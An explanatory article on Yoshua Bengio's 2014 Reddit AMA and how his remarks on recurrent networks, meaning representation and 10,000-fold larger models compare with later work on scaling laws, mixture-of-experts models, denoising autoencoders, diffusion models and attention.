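# Yoshua Bengio's 2014 Reddit AMA on deep learning and human-level AI

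## The 2014 question session and the answers quoted in print

Yoshua Bengio is a computer scientist at the University of Montreal and one of the founders of deep learning, the method behind most of today's artificial intelligence. In February 2014 he held an "Ask Me Anything" session, or AMA, on the Reddit forum r/MachineLearning. In an AMA, anybody may post a question and the guest types replies.

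Analytics Vidhya's *Get Knowledge from Best Ever Data Science Discussions on Reddit* (2016) printed highlights from five AMAs with well-known researchers. It includes three of Bengio's answers, on working at a university, on a type of network that reads sequences, and on what computers would need in order to understand language. This account of the session relies on those three excerpts. They are a small selection, and none gives a date for human-level AI, or AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks.

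### Why Bengio was worth asking

In the last week of January 2014, Google reportedly paid more than $400 million for DeepMind, a London startup that had not yet released a product. In MIT Technology Review's *Is Google Cornering the Market on Deep Learning?* (2014), Bengio explained the price by saying that the world had only about 50 deep learning experts, many of them still graduate students, and that roughly a dozen worked at DeepMind. If those estimates were right, the deal gave Google about a quarter of the world's experts. Google had already bought a company belonging to Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, and Facebook had hired Yann LeCun of New York University to run its new deep learning group.

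The magazine named Hinton, LeCun and Bengio as the three people usually considered the originators of deep learning. Bengio was a good person to question in public because he knew the subject from the inside and, as the only one of the three who had stayed wholly in academia, had no employer's products to protect.

Few people would have come to such a session ten years earlier. In *Springtime for AI* (Scientific American, June 2016), Bengio recalled that in the mid-2000s it was hard to publish work on neural networks, or even to persuade graduate students to take it up. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, funded by the government and private donors, kept a small group going, led by Hinton and including LeCun and Bengio.

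### Networks, parameters and representations

A neural network is a program built from many simple units, usually arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer below, multiplies each one by the strength of the connection it came through, adds up the results, and uses the sum to compute the number it passes to the layer above. The connection strengths are the network's parameters, and their number is the usual measure of a model's size.

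In the Scientific American article, Bengio explains training using photographs of sunsets. The network guesses what a picture shows, and an algorithm, rather than a person, then shifts the parameters very slightly towards values that would have given a better guess. After a great many pictures, the network should recognise sunsets it has not seen before. Researchers test it on new pictures because a network that had only memorised its examples would be useless.

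The sunset case is an example of supervised learning, because a person has attached the word "sunset" to each training picture. Supervised learning works well, but somebody has to do the labelling. Unsupervised learning looks for structure in unlabelled data. *Why Deep Learning Is Suddenly Changing Your Life* (Parloff, 2016) describes the best-known attempt of the period, Google's "cat experiment" of 2012. Researchers fed 10 million unlabelled images from YouTube videos to a network spread over 1,000 computers. Afterwards they found a unit in the top layer that responded strongly to cats and another that responded to human faces. They found none for cars, and many units responded to things the researchers had no word for.

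The cat unit is part of a representation, the set of internal features a network uses to encode its input. Older systems depended on features that engineers designed, which took a great deal of labour. In *Deep Learning of Representations*, Bengio (2013) defines deep learning as a procedure that discovers several levels of representation, with higher levels more abstract than lower ones. Parloff reports Hinton's example of a network that processes photographs of birds. Units in the first layer detect edges. Units in the next layer detect corners where two edges meet, such as the angle of a beak, and units above those detect rough circles, such as a head. Near the top, a unit responds when a beak-like angle repeatedly appears beside a head-like circle.

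*Representation Learning* (Bengio, Courville and Vincent, 2012) sets out another argument for learning features in this way, based on counting. If a system sorts its inputs into separate boxes, each with its own set of parameters, the number of parameters it needs grows in proportion to the number of kinds of input it must tell apart. If it instead describes each input by N features that can each be on or off independently, it has up to 2<sup>N</sup> possible descriptions, while the number of parameters still grows only in proportion to N. Thirty such features can in principle separate about a billion cases. The network needs fewer parameters because it reuses features. For example, whatever it learns about fur from pictures of cats also applies to dogs. A real network reaches the maximum of 2<sup>N</sup> only if the features it finds vary independently.

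### What deep learning could do by early 2014

A result in the annual ImageNet contest in October 2012 converted most sceptics. Programs had to name the main object in a photograph, choosing from 1,000 categories, with five guesses allowed. The previous best error rate was 26.1%. A network by Hinton's students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, working with Hinton, brought it down to 15.3%. Accuracy rose from about 74% to about 85% and errors fell by about two fifths, so Parloff overstates the gain in writing of "almost twice the accuracy" of the nearest competitor. It was still a large improvement for a contest where progress usually came in small steps.

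Deep learning had improved speech recognition earlier. Bengio and colleagues cite a Microsoft system, released in 2012, that cut the word error rate by about 30% on four major benchmarks, including a drop from 27.4% to 18.5% on one of them. The older models in that comparison had learned from the same 309 hours of speech, so the gain came from the method rather than extra data. According to Bengio, by 2013 Google, Microsoft, Apple, IBM and Baidu were all investing in deep learning, and speech recognition had become the first widely distributed consumer product to use it.

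Hardware was part of the explanation. Researchers had found that graphics chips made for video games could speed up training by a factor of ten to a hundred. Large labelled collections such as ImageNet supplied the examples. But the successes were narrow. Bengio acknowledged in his 2013 paper that machines read handwritten digits at roughly human level but were far from that level in general object recognition, scene understanding, speech and language.

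### The three answers

In his answer about academia, Bengio said he liked choosing what to work on, pursuing long-term goals, working for the benefit of humanity rather than for one company, and talking about his work freely. He added that colleagues in the large industrial laboratories had some of that freedom too, to varying degrees. A month earlier he had given MIT Technology Review a similar account, saying that ten times the pay would not make him happier. Staying in academia also had practical benefits. Companies could see that they would soon run out of people to hire and had begun to send grants, and Bengio planned to go from four graduate students to 15 that year.

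The second answer concerns recurrent networks. An ordinary network takes an input of fixed size, such as a photograph of so many pixels. Sentences and recordings come in all lengths. A recurrent network reads them one item at a time and carries a memory forward. If x<sub>t</sub> is the item at step t and h<sub>t−1</sub> is the memory left over from the step before, the network computes a new memory

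h<sub>t</sub> = f(x<sub>t</sub>, h<sub>t−1</sub>)

and applies the same function f, with the same parameters, at every step. The length of the input therefore does not matter. Bengio called such networks, together with recursive ones (which generalise the idea to structures such as the parse tree of a sentence), "really useful tools" for modelling dependencies in objects of variable size. The examples in the answer include machine translation, sentiment analysis, handwriting and speech recognition, "especially the language part".

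That last qualification fits a result that Bengio and colleagues had reviewed. Tomas Mikolov and colleagues had used a recurrent network as the language model in a speech recogniser, where it estimates how likely each next word is and so helps to choose between phrases that sound alike. Perplexity, which is roughly the number of next words the model still treats as likely, fell from 140 to 102, and the recogniser's word error rate on a benchmark of *Wall Street Journal* text fell from 17.2% to 14.4%. Bengio's answer also mentions progress in training recurrent networks, which his own theoretical work had suggested would have trouble retrieving information from much earlier in a sequence. The transformer, a later design, has since replaced them in most language work.

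In the third answer, the one most relevant to human-level AI, Bengio said that the key to actual "natural language understanding" was to design algorithms "that will be able to learn to represent meaning". In 2014 researchers could partly do this for single words. A network could learn a list of numbers for each word, called an embedding, and use the same list across many tasks. The meaning of a whole sentence or argument is much harder to encode, because it depends on how the words combine and on what the reader knows about the world.

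The second obstacle Bengio named was computational. He said models needed to be much larger, "say 10000x bigger", but that waiting 10,000 times longer for them to train was impractical. The "say" suggests he meant an order of magnitude, not a calculated figure. If training time grows in proportion to size, a network that took a week to train in 2014 would take about 190 years at 10,000 times the size on the same machines.

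Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of recurrent networks whose AMA Analytics Vidhya also excerpted, expected computers to become 10,000 times faster for the same price within 20 years. At that rate, faster hardware alone would have supplied Bengio's factor in the mid-2030s. Reaching it sooner required more machines or better algorithms, and developers have enlarged their models by factors of that order well ahead of Schmidhuber's schedule.

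### LeCun and Hinton on the same forum

LeCun held an AMA on 15 May 2014, and FastML's *Yann LeCun's answers from the Reddit AMA* collects the replies. LeCun said the Montreal group had focused a lot on unsupervised learning and had applied it more to text than to images. He named the denoising auto-encoder as one of the group's methods. This network is trained without labels to restore data from a damaged copy, which it can do only by learning what such data normally look like.

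LeCun said the recent practical successes in images and speech had all used purely supervised learning, and he attributed them largely to bigger datasets and faster computers. Unsupervised training still helped when labels were scarce, as in his own laboratory's work on detecting pedestrians. He wrote that "everyone agrees that the future is in unsupervised learning", but added that few in the field believed they had a good solution. When Bengio called for algorithms that learn to represent meaning, the group he led had committed heavily to unsupervised methods, which had so far had little commercial success.

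Hinton gave a numerical reason for making the same bet, in an answer that Analytics Vidhya excerpted. The brain has about 10<sup>14</sup> synapses, which correspond to a network's parameters, and a person lives for about 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, so the brain has to set about 10<sup>5</sup> synapses for every second of life. Teachers supply labels far too slowly for that, and only sensory input provides enough information. The argument is loose because it ignores any wiring people are born with, but the gap is so wide that the conclusion would still hold after a fairly large correction.

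Hinton's AMA took place in November 2014. Judging by KDnuggets' *Geoff Hinton AMA*, much of it dealt with how far the brain resembles an artificial network. Hinton also made a prediction with a date, which Bengio did not do in his quoted answers. According to KDnuggets' *Geoffrey Hinton talks about Deep Learning, Google and Everything*, he thought video and text would be the most exciting areas of the next five years, and said he would be disappointed if by the end of that period, in November 2019, no system could "watch a YouTube video and tell a story about what happened".

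Work began almost at once. In December 2014, *Translating Videos to Natural Language Using Deep Recurrent Neural Networks* (Venugopalan, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2014) presented the first single network to go from video to text. It produced one sentence for each YouTube clip of 10 to 25 seconds. An image network turned every tenth frame into a list of 4,096 numbers, the program averaged these lists, and a recurrent network generated a sentence from the average. Given a clip of a cat wrestling with a ferret, the system produced a sentence about a cat playing with a toy. Averaging the frames also discarded the order of events, so the system could hardly have told a story.

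Four years later, Park, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Inference for Multi-Sentence Video Description*, still considered the field "in its infancy". Their aim, a coherent paragraph, was closer to Hinton's. One of the existing systems they examined described a person "riding a board on a board". Their own system correctly mentioned parasailing, but it placed the opening scene in a field when the people were standing on sand. It also needed someone to mark beforehand where each event in the video began and ended.

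*TRECVID 2019* (2020) reports what is probably the fairest test at the deadline, an evaluation supported by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Ten teams entered programs that wrote one sentence about clips of roughly 6 to 10 seconds, and people scored the captions from 0 to 100. Human scoring matters because one video has many correct descriptions, which automatic measures handle poorly, as the survey *Video Description* (2018) explains. No program matched the level of the captions written by people, even though those people had on average rated the clips as easy to describe. The programs did best on clips of a single object with little movement and worst on clips with unusual objects and actions, some of which showed a lot of activity.

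Hinton therefore had grounds for disappointment in November 2019, though the ability arrived some years later. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a model that can take in about three hours of video at once and build a quiz to test whether students have understood it.

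## Models 10,000 times larger: what Bengio said was needed and what was built

Bengio said researchers needed to be able to build models 10,000 times larger, but he gave no date. He had explained why in a paper on deep learning published the year before. He argued that a machine that understands the world about as well as people do must contain many times more knowledge than the networks of 2013 could capture, so it will need many more parameters. In practice, larger networks also kept giving better results, as long as researchers stopped them from memorising their training examples. One popular way to do this was dropout, which switches off a random half of the units at each training step so that no unit comes to depend on particular others.

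In June 2014, four months after the AMA, Cho and Bengio (2014) wrote in *Exponentially Increasing the Capacity-to-Computation Ratio for Conditional Computation in Deep Learning* that artificial networks still had fewer neurons than a frog's brain and several orders of magnitude fewer than a mammal's. They wanted 100 or 1,000 times more computing power, to use for both larger models and larger datasets. Bengio's figures varied, but he consistently wanted growth of several orders of magnitude, sooner than better hardware alone would allow.

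### Obstacles to training larger networks

The usual way to train a network is stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the network's parameters slightly after each batch of examples. Each update starts from the parameters the previous one produced, so the updates have to happen in order. But by 2013, computers were gaining power mostly by adding processors that work in parallel, which does little to speed up a sequence of updates like this.

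Google had found a partial solution to this problem. It ran copies of a network on many machines, each with its own share of the data, and let them exchange parameters without waiting for one another. Bengio had explored the same idea a decade earlier. He considered the versions with thousands of machines very inefficient because the machines had to keep exchanging parameters.

Bengio also suspected that each training step is less effective in a larger network. If so, a network ten times the size would need more than ten times the computation, and he thought the amount needed was likely to grow "much worse than linearly". He cited an experiment from his own laboratory.

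In *Big Neural Networks Waste Capacity*, Dauphin and Bengio (2013) trained networks with a single hidden layer (a layer between input and output) on the 1.2 million training photographs of the 2010 ImageNet contest. They varied the number of units in that layer from 1,000 to 15,000 and gave every network 300 passes through the data. Researchers usually care more about mistakes on new photographs, but Dauphin and Bengio counted mistakes on the training photographs to test whether training could make use of extra units at all. They measured how many mistakes were removed per added unit.

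Dauphin and Bengio compared gradient descent with the crudest use of a new unit, which is to memorise one photograph that the network gets wrong and so remove one mistake. Between 1,000 and 2,000 units, the number of mistakes that gradient descent removed per added unit fell by a factor of ten, and beyond 5,000 units it was lower than with memorising. They suspected that the training method was the cause. Gradient descent adjusts each parameter as if all the others would stay fixed, and more of those adjustments may interfere with one another in a larger network. They expected the problem to be worse in deeper networks.

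The test was narrow because the networks had only one hidden layer, worked from ready-made image features instead of raw pixels, and used an older type of unit than the winning ImageNet network of 2012. It was an open question in 2014 whether the problem would appear in other designs.

### What larger models gain

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues measured the gains from size over a far wider range in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained transformers to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in web text. The models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, excluding word embeddings, and the datasets from 22 million tokens to 23 billion. They scored the models by their loss, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a lower loss means better predictions.

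When only the number of parameters N holds a model back, the loss follows

L(N) = (8.8 × 10<sup>13</sup> / N)<sup>0.076</sup>

and when only the number of training tokens D holds it back,

L(D) = (5.4 × 10<sup>13</sup> / D)<sup>0.095</sup>.

Doubling the parameters therefore cuts the loss by about 5%. Multiplying them by 10,000 cuts it roughly in half, because 10,000<sup>−0.076</sup> is about 0.5. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so halving the loss reduces perplexity to its square root, for example from 100 to 10. This is a large improvement, but it depends on having enough text to train the larger model.

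These returns also diminish, but much more gently than those Dauphin and Bengio had seen. Under the formula for N, doubling a model's size slightly more than halves the benefit of each further parameter, whereas in the 2013 experiment one doubling cut the benefit of each further unit tenfold. The comparison is rough, because one measures loss and the other counts mistakes, but larger transformers clearly did not waste their capacity in the same way. They also needed fewer examples than small ones to reach a given loss. Depth made little difference. Kaplan and colleagues found that a network with 6 wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

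Updates that must run in order also proved less of a problem than Bengio had feared. His 2013 paper had mentioned that large batches make parallel work easier, because many processors can share the examples in one batch. Kaplan and colleagues found that the most useful batch size grows as the loss falls, reaching one to two million tokens for the largest models they could train. They estimated that if a developer uses computation as efficiently as possible, the number of successive updates grows only as C<sup>0.03</sup>, where C is the total computation. A billion times more computation would then require less than twice as many updates.

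### How much computation 10,000 times the size requires

The computation needed to train a model, or "compute" for short, is the number of arithmetic operations in the whole run. Each token costs about two operations per parameter for the prediction and another four for working out the corrections, which gives

C ≈ 6ND.

A developer with more compute has to decide how much to use for a bigger model and how much for more text. Kaplan and colleagues advised using most of it for size, with the number of parameters N growing as C<sup>0.73</sup> and the number of training tokens D only as C<sup>0.27</sup>, where C is compute. Developers largely followed this advice. OpenAI trained GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind trained Gopher, with 280 billion, on about 300 billion tokens each.

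For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models, with between 70 million and over 16 billion parameters. They found instead that model and data should grow in equal proportion, each roughly as the square root of C. Developers shrink the size of the updates over the course of training, and this works best if the shrinking ends when the data do. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for runs of every length, which made training on smaller amounts of data look less effective than it was and explains part of the disagreement.

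The new study also fitted a single formula for the loss:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N<sup>0.34</sup> + 410.7 / D<sup>0.28</sup>

The constant 1.69 is the estimated loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because no one can predict every word. The next term is the penalty for having a limited number of parameters, and the last is the penalty for limited training data. For Gopher, the size penalty is about 0.05 and the data penalty is about 0.25, so by this estimate the model was more than large enough but was trained on too little text.

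DeepMind tested the idea by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same compute as training Gopher, which had four times as many parameters. The formula gives a loss of 1.94 for Chinchilla and 1.99 for Gopher. On MMLU, a collection of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6% correctly and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla also did better on nearly every other test.

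This makes it possible to price Bengio's factor. The table shows what happens when the number of parameters grows 10,000-fold.

| How the data grow | Growth in data | Growth in compute |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | none | 10,000-fold |
| As Kaplan and colleagues advised | about 30-fold | about 300,000-fold |
| In proportion to the model, as Hoffmann and colleagues advised | 10,000-fold | 100-million-fold |

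Hoffmann and colleagues projected the computation needed for almost exactly this increase in model size. They estimated that optimally training a model with 1 billion parameters would take 1.21 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations, and one with 10 trillion would take 1.30 × 10<sup>28</sup>, about 107 million times as many.

Such figures are uncertain for models so much larger than those tested. The same study's three methods agree on the general pattern, but their estimates for a model with 10 trillion parameters range from 216 trillion to 1,425 trillion tokens. The rule of equal growth is better supported. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that the two exponents in the formula are nearly equal, so the best number of tokens per parameter stays almost constant as compute budgets grow. Hoffmann and colleagues' main estimate of that number is about 20.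 *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) cites later work that also found roughly proportional growth, though with fewer tokens per parameter when the text is of higher quality.

Bengio was therefore right that the compute needed would rise much faster than the size of the model, but he expected this because he thought large networks would be hard to optimise. Large transformers turned out to train well, and they need the extra compute mainly because they have to train on more text to make full use of their size. If a network took a week to train in 2014, a run with 100 million times the compute would take about 1.9 million years on the same machines. It would still take about 190 years on the 10,000-fold faster computers that Schmidhuber expected.

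### Running only part of the network

Bengio proposed making models larger without a proportional increase in the computation needed to run them. His method was conditional computation, which runs only the parts of a network that a particular input needs, whereas an ordinary network uses every parameter to process every example.

An older method, the decision tree, already had this property. As in a game of twenty questions, each answer rules out a whole branch, so a tree with a million end points needs only about 20 questions to reach one of them. But trees handle cases unlike those they learned from poorly, because each end point learns only from the examples that reach it. Bengio wanted a network with the same property, but with features that many kinds of input could share.

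Suppose a unit would normally output f(x) for an input x. A second unit, the gate, computes g(x) from the same input, and the network passes on the product g(x)·f(x). If g(x) is exactly zero, the product is zero whatever f(x) is, so the computer can skip calculating f(x), which it can't do if g(x) is only close to zero. The savings are large only if most gates are fully shut for any given input, a condition known as sparse activation. A gated unit can also act as a gate for others, which saves more computation. Bengio wanted many gates to be open at once, in different combinations for different inputs, so that different kinds of input could still share features.

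The hard part is training the gates. Gradient descent depends on how the error changes when a parameter moves slightly, but a slight move usually leaves an on-or-off decision unchanged. While a gate stays shut, training also provides no evidence about whether the unit behind it would have helped. If the choice comes at the end of the network, the program can try all the options and compare the errors. This is impractical in the middle of a network, where just 20 gates allow about a million combinations. Bengio suggested making the gates partly random, so that every option is tried occasionally and the gates can learn from the results.

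The June 2014 paper proposed an extreme version of the idea, in which a layer derives k yes-or-no answers from its input and uses them to select its weights from 2<sup>k</sup> possible sets. Cho and Bengio calculated that this raises the number of parameters per unit of computation by a factor of 2<sup>k</sup>/k. At k = 18 that is about 14,600, already more than the 10,000 Bengio had asked for. But each set of weights would be trained on very few examples. To reduce this problem, Cho and Bengio arranged the weights in a tree, where the first few answers select weights that many examples share and the later ones add small corrections. They also raised the possibility that training the gates might be unnecessary if the gates divided up the inputs sensibly. The paper reported no experiments.

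The version that became popular is the mixture of experts, which Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google used in very large language networks in 2017. Some layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router that scores all of them for each token. Only the few experts with the highest scores run, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by their scores. The scores of the selected experts can vary smoothly, so gradient descent can adjust them, which removes much of the difficulty of training gates. Shazeer's team also added random noise to the scores before selecting experts, an approach similar to Bengio's suggestion.

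By 2021 Google had used the method to build the Switch Transformer, with 1.7 trillion parameters, and GLaM, with 1.2 trillion. Hoffmann and colleagues mention a study in which the method's benefit shrank as models grew, though they thought the study might understate the gains because it kept the amount of training data fixed. Developers kept using the method in some of the strongest open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A well-known example is DeepSeek-V3, released in China at the end of 2024.

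*Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that has 1 trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion for any one token. It was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. Counting only the active parameters, 6ND comes to about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Hoffmann and colleagues had estimated 1.27 × 10<sup>26</sup>, roughly 40 times as many, for an ordinary model with a trillion parameters. An ordinary model of that size and training would probably predict text better, but few developers could have afforded it.

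Its successor Kimi K3, announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. According to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), it activates 104 billion of them and 16 of its 896 experts at a time. In October Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which also has 2.8 trillion parameters and which the company describes as K3 with much more training after the initial stage. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) put K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best proprietary models on 3 December 2026.

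### When models became 10,000 times larger

The size of a model 10,000 times larger depends on which network is the starting point. The most famous network at the time of the AMA was the winner of the 2012 ImageNet contest, now known as AlexNet. It had about 60 million parameters, so a model 10,000 times larger would have about 600 billion. But Bengio was talking about language, so a better match is the translation network that Ilya Sutskever and colleagues at Google published in September 2014. It had about 384 million parameters, and a model 10,000 times larger would have about 3.84 trillion.

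| Model | Parameters | Multiple of AlexNet | Multiple of the 2014 translation network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch Transformer (2021) | 1.7 trillion | 28,000 | 4,400 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG (2022) | 530 billion | 8,800 | 1,400 |
| Kimi K2 (2025), total | 1 trillion | 17,000 | 2,600 |
| Kimi K2, active | 32 billion | 530 | 83 |
| Kimi K3 (2026), total | 2.8 trillion | 47,000 | 7,300 |
| Kimi K3, active | 104 billion | 1,700 | 270 |

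With AlexNet as the baseline, the Switch Transformer had passed the 10,000-fold target by 2021, seven years after the AMA. Megatron-Turing NLG, the largest dense language model that Hoffmann and colleagues knew of in early 2022, fell about 12% short.

With the translation network as the baseline, the target is 3.84 trillion parameters, and Kimi K3 reaches almost three quarters of it with 2.8 trillion. Kimi calls K3 the first open model of that size, so no open-weight model had reached the target when it was announced. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the sizes of their leading models, so there is no way to tell if or when any of those reached it.

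But for each token, Kimi K3 uses only about 270 times as many parameters as the translation network had. Most of the growth in size between the two therefore depends on conditional computation, the remedy Bengio was promoting in 2013 and 2014.

Training takes longer than it used to, but far less than 10,000 times as long. Dauphin and Bengio's 2013 runs lasted between 10 and 28 hours on gaming graphics chips. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on a mixture-of-experts model, gives a planned training time of about 70 days on 512 Nvidia B200 chips. That is about 60 times as long as the longest 2013 run, while 10,000 times as long would be 32 years.

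## Learning without labels and machine understanding of language

A model 10,000 times larger needs far more training examples, and people could never have labelled enough of them. Bengio made the case for learning without labels in August 2014, six months after the AMA, in a message to panellists at the Technion, a university in Israel. He had watched a recording of their debate on the merits of deep learning. Nuit Blanche's *Yoshua Bengio's view on Deep Learning* (2014) reproduces the message.

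Bengio gave two main reasons for learning without labels. Unlabelled data are abundant, and a system that has already learned good representations can pick up a new category from very few labelled examples, which researchers call transfer learning. For example, a network that already has features for fur, hooves and stripes should need only a few labelled pictures of okapis. Bengio added that the earlier learning has to be related to the new task, as it does for people.

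The evidence in the message is mixed. Bengio's group had won two transfer learning contests in 2011 with unsupervised methods, which supports both halves of the argument: that good representations are valuable, and that a network can learn them without labels. He also cited AlexNet, which could extend what it had learned from 1,000 categories of object to new ones. But people had labelled all of AlexNet's training pictures, so it supports only the first half.

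### Learning by removing noise

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input. An encoder turns the input into a representation, and a decoder turns the representation back into the input. A network that simply copied its input would do this perfectly and learn nothing useful. The denoising autoencoder, which LeCun had mentioned in his AMA, rules out copying by damaging the input first. The program adds random noise ε to a training example x, and the network has to recover x. If r is the function the network computes, training minimises the average of

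‖r(x + ε) − x‖²

over all the examples and the noise.

Alain and Bengio (2012), in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*, worked out what such a network learns. If the noise is Gaussian with a small variance σ², the best possible reconstruction is approximately

r(x) ≈ x + σ² · d log p(x)/dx

where p(x) is the probability density of the data at x. The derivative on the right, known as the score, gives the direction in which data become more common and how steeply they do so. Dividing the network's correction, r(x) − x, by σ² therefore gives an estimate of the score, even though training never uses p itself, only samples from it.

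Suppose the data are people's heights, which follow a Gaussian with a mean of 170 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm. Then log p(x) is −(x − 170)²/200 plus a constant, and the score is (170 − x)/100. At 190 cm it is −0.20, and the minus sign means that shorter heights are more common. Now add measurement noise with a standard deviation of 5 cm, or a variance of 25. A reading of 190 could come from a shorter person or a taller one, but there are more of the shorter people. The best estimate is a weighted average of the reading and the mean:

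r(190) = (100 × 190 + 25 × 170) / 125 = 186

The correction is −4, and dividing it by 25 gives −0.16, which is already close to the true score. With a noise variance of 1, the same calculation gives −0.198.

The −0.16 is also the exact score of the noisy readings, which is −20/125 because their variance is 125. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that this relation, Tweedie's formula, holds at every noise level.

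According to *Generalized Denoising Auto-Encoders as Generative Models* (2013), Pascal Vincent found the link between denoising and the score for certain autoencoders in 2011, and Alain and Bengio generalised it. The result also corrected Bengio's belief that a network would reconstruct an input accurately only if the input was probable. The score is zero at the bottom of a valley between two probability peaks as well as at the top of a peak, so the network also changes some improbable inputs only slightly.

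A program that can estimate the score can generate new data by starting at a random point and repeatedly moving towards more probable ones, with a little randomness at each step. The images that unsupervised networks produced in this period were poor. In early 2016 Bengio told the interviewer David Beyer that machines already dreamed, "but in a blurry way".

Four years later, Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, produced sharp images by training one network to remove noise at 1,000 different levels. For each example, the training program picks an image x<sub>0</sub> and a level t, and mixes the image with noise:

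x<sub>t</sub> = √a<sub>t</sub> · x<sub>0</sub> + √(1 − a<sub>t</sub>) · ε

The number a<sub>t</sub> falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as t rises, so the last level is practically pure noise. The network receives x<sub>t</sub> and t and predicts ε, and training minimises the squared error of that prediction. Dividing the predicted noise by −√(1 − a<sub>t</sub>) gives an estimate of the score. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and applies the network 1,000 times, removing some of the predicted noise each time and adding a little fresh noise at every step but the last.

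On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, this model scored 3.17 on a measure of the distance between generated and real images, where lower is better. The best earlier result the paper lists for a model without category labels was 3.26. Training with the standard mathematical objective gave 13.51, and the score reached 3.17 only when Ho and colleagues gave less weight to the lowest noise levels. This shifted training towards the harder task of removing heavier noise, whereas Alain and Bengio's theorem concerned small noise.

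Diffusion models are not simply a continuation of the Montreal work, because the original idea came from thermodynamics, and Ho and colleagues presented the connection with denoising and the score as a new finding. That connection has lasted, and *Which Tokens to Merge?* (2026) still describes image diffusion in terms of noise prediction and the score. Generators that follow written prompts must learn from captions as well as images.

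### The methods that dropped out

Two other methods from Bengio's 2014 message have largely disappeared. One, the restricted Boltzmann machine, has a layer of units for the data and a layer for hidden features, with connections only between the layers. Training raises the probability the machine assigns to real data. These machines were part of the winning entry in Netflix's million-dollar contest to predict film ratings.

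Deep networks were very sensitive to their initial parameters, so from 2006 researchers first trained them without labels, one layer at a time from the bottom up. Each new layer learned the structure of the previous layer's output. Researchers then trained the whole network with labels. This layer-by-layer pretraining revived deep learning, and autoencoders were one kind of model that could be stacked this way.

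Bengio's laboratory helped make pre-training unnecessary. In 2010 Xavier Glorot and Bengio showed that well-chosen initial parameters were enough to train deep networks directly. Rectifiers, which are units that output max(0, x), and larger labelled datasets also helped. In his August 2014 message, Bengio acknowledged that researchers were moving into territory where "you don't need pre-training anymore". Around 2020, he told Smith in *The Future of ML* that people had realised this in about 2010 or 2011. He added that supervised learning would still not be enough for human-level AI, because humans need much less supervision.

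The word "pretraining" soon came back into use, but it now means training a whole network at once on a large amount of unlabelled data, usually text.

### Predicting the next word

In 2000, Bengio, Ducharme and Vincent had already used the method behind today's language models. In *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model*, they trained a network to predict the next word of a text from the few words before it. The standard models then counted how often short sequences of words occurred. Counting works poorly for longer sequences because almost none of them have appeared before. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words, there are 10<sup>50</sup> possible sequences of ten. Counting also treats all words as unrelated, so a sentence about a cat walking in a bedroom doesn't help predict one about a dog running in a room.

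In the 2000 model, every word has its own embedding, a list of 30 numbers in one experiment and 100 in another. The network takes the lists for the preceding words and computes a score h<sub>i</sub> for each word i in the vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

P(next word is i) = e<sup>h<sub>i</sub></sup> / Σ<sub>j</sub> e<sup>h<sub>j</sub></sup>

Training adjusts the list of numbers that represents each word, along with the rest of the network, to raise the logarithm of the probability of the word that actually came next. "Cat" and "dog" occur in similar places, so they get similar lists, and what the network learns about one carries over to the other.

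On the Brown corpus, a varied collection of English, the best version had a perplexity of 258, compared with 348 for counting. On 32 million words of French from the Canadian parliament, the figures were 44.8 and 54.1. Both versions combined the network with the counts, but the network alone also beat counting. Another experiment kept the word lists fixed, using values calculated beforehand from word statistics. Perplexity rose from 265 to 345.8, barely better than counting, so nearly all the gain depended on learning the representation as part of the task.

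This is self-supervised learning, because the right answer comes from the text itself. Kaplan and colleagues measured the same training goal in their scaling laws 20 years later, but the amount of text and the kind of network had changed. The best-performing networks in 2000 could use only five to eight words of context, and Bengio and colleagues suggested recurrent networks as a way to use more.

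### From recurrent networks to attention and back

According to Analytics Vidhya, Bengio also named speech synthesis and handwriting synthesis in the AMA as uses for recurrent networks. Of the uses he named, translation changed fastest. In mid-2014, a typical neural translation system used one recurrent network to compress a sentence into a single list of numbers, which did not work well for long sentences, and another to write the translation from that list.

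In September 2014, Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Bengio published a solution in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*. Their system keeps the memory h<sub>j</sub> from every position j in the original sentence. Before it writes output word i, a small network scores how relevant each position is, and softmax turns these scores into weights w<sub>ij</sub> that add up to 1. The system then computes

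c<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>j</sub> w<sub>ij</sub> h<sub>j</sub>

and uses c<sub>i</sub> to choose the word. This is attention. On English-to-French translation it raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 17.8 to 26.8.

Success at a larger scale took another two years. Cho's *Brief Summary of the Panel Discussion at DL Workshop @ICML 2015* records that in the summer of 2015 Bengio still thought deep learning had not revolutionised language processing, despite huge progress over the previous year. In slides from January 2017, Bengio (2017) reported that the approach worked on the very large datasets behind Google Translate, with especially strong results when people rated the translations. The networks in Google's system were still recurrent.

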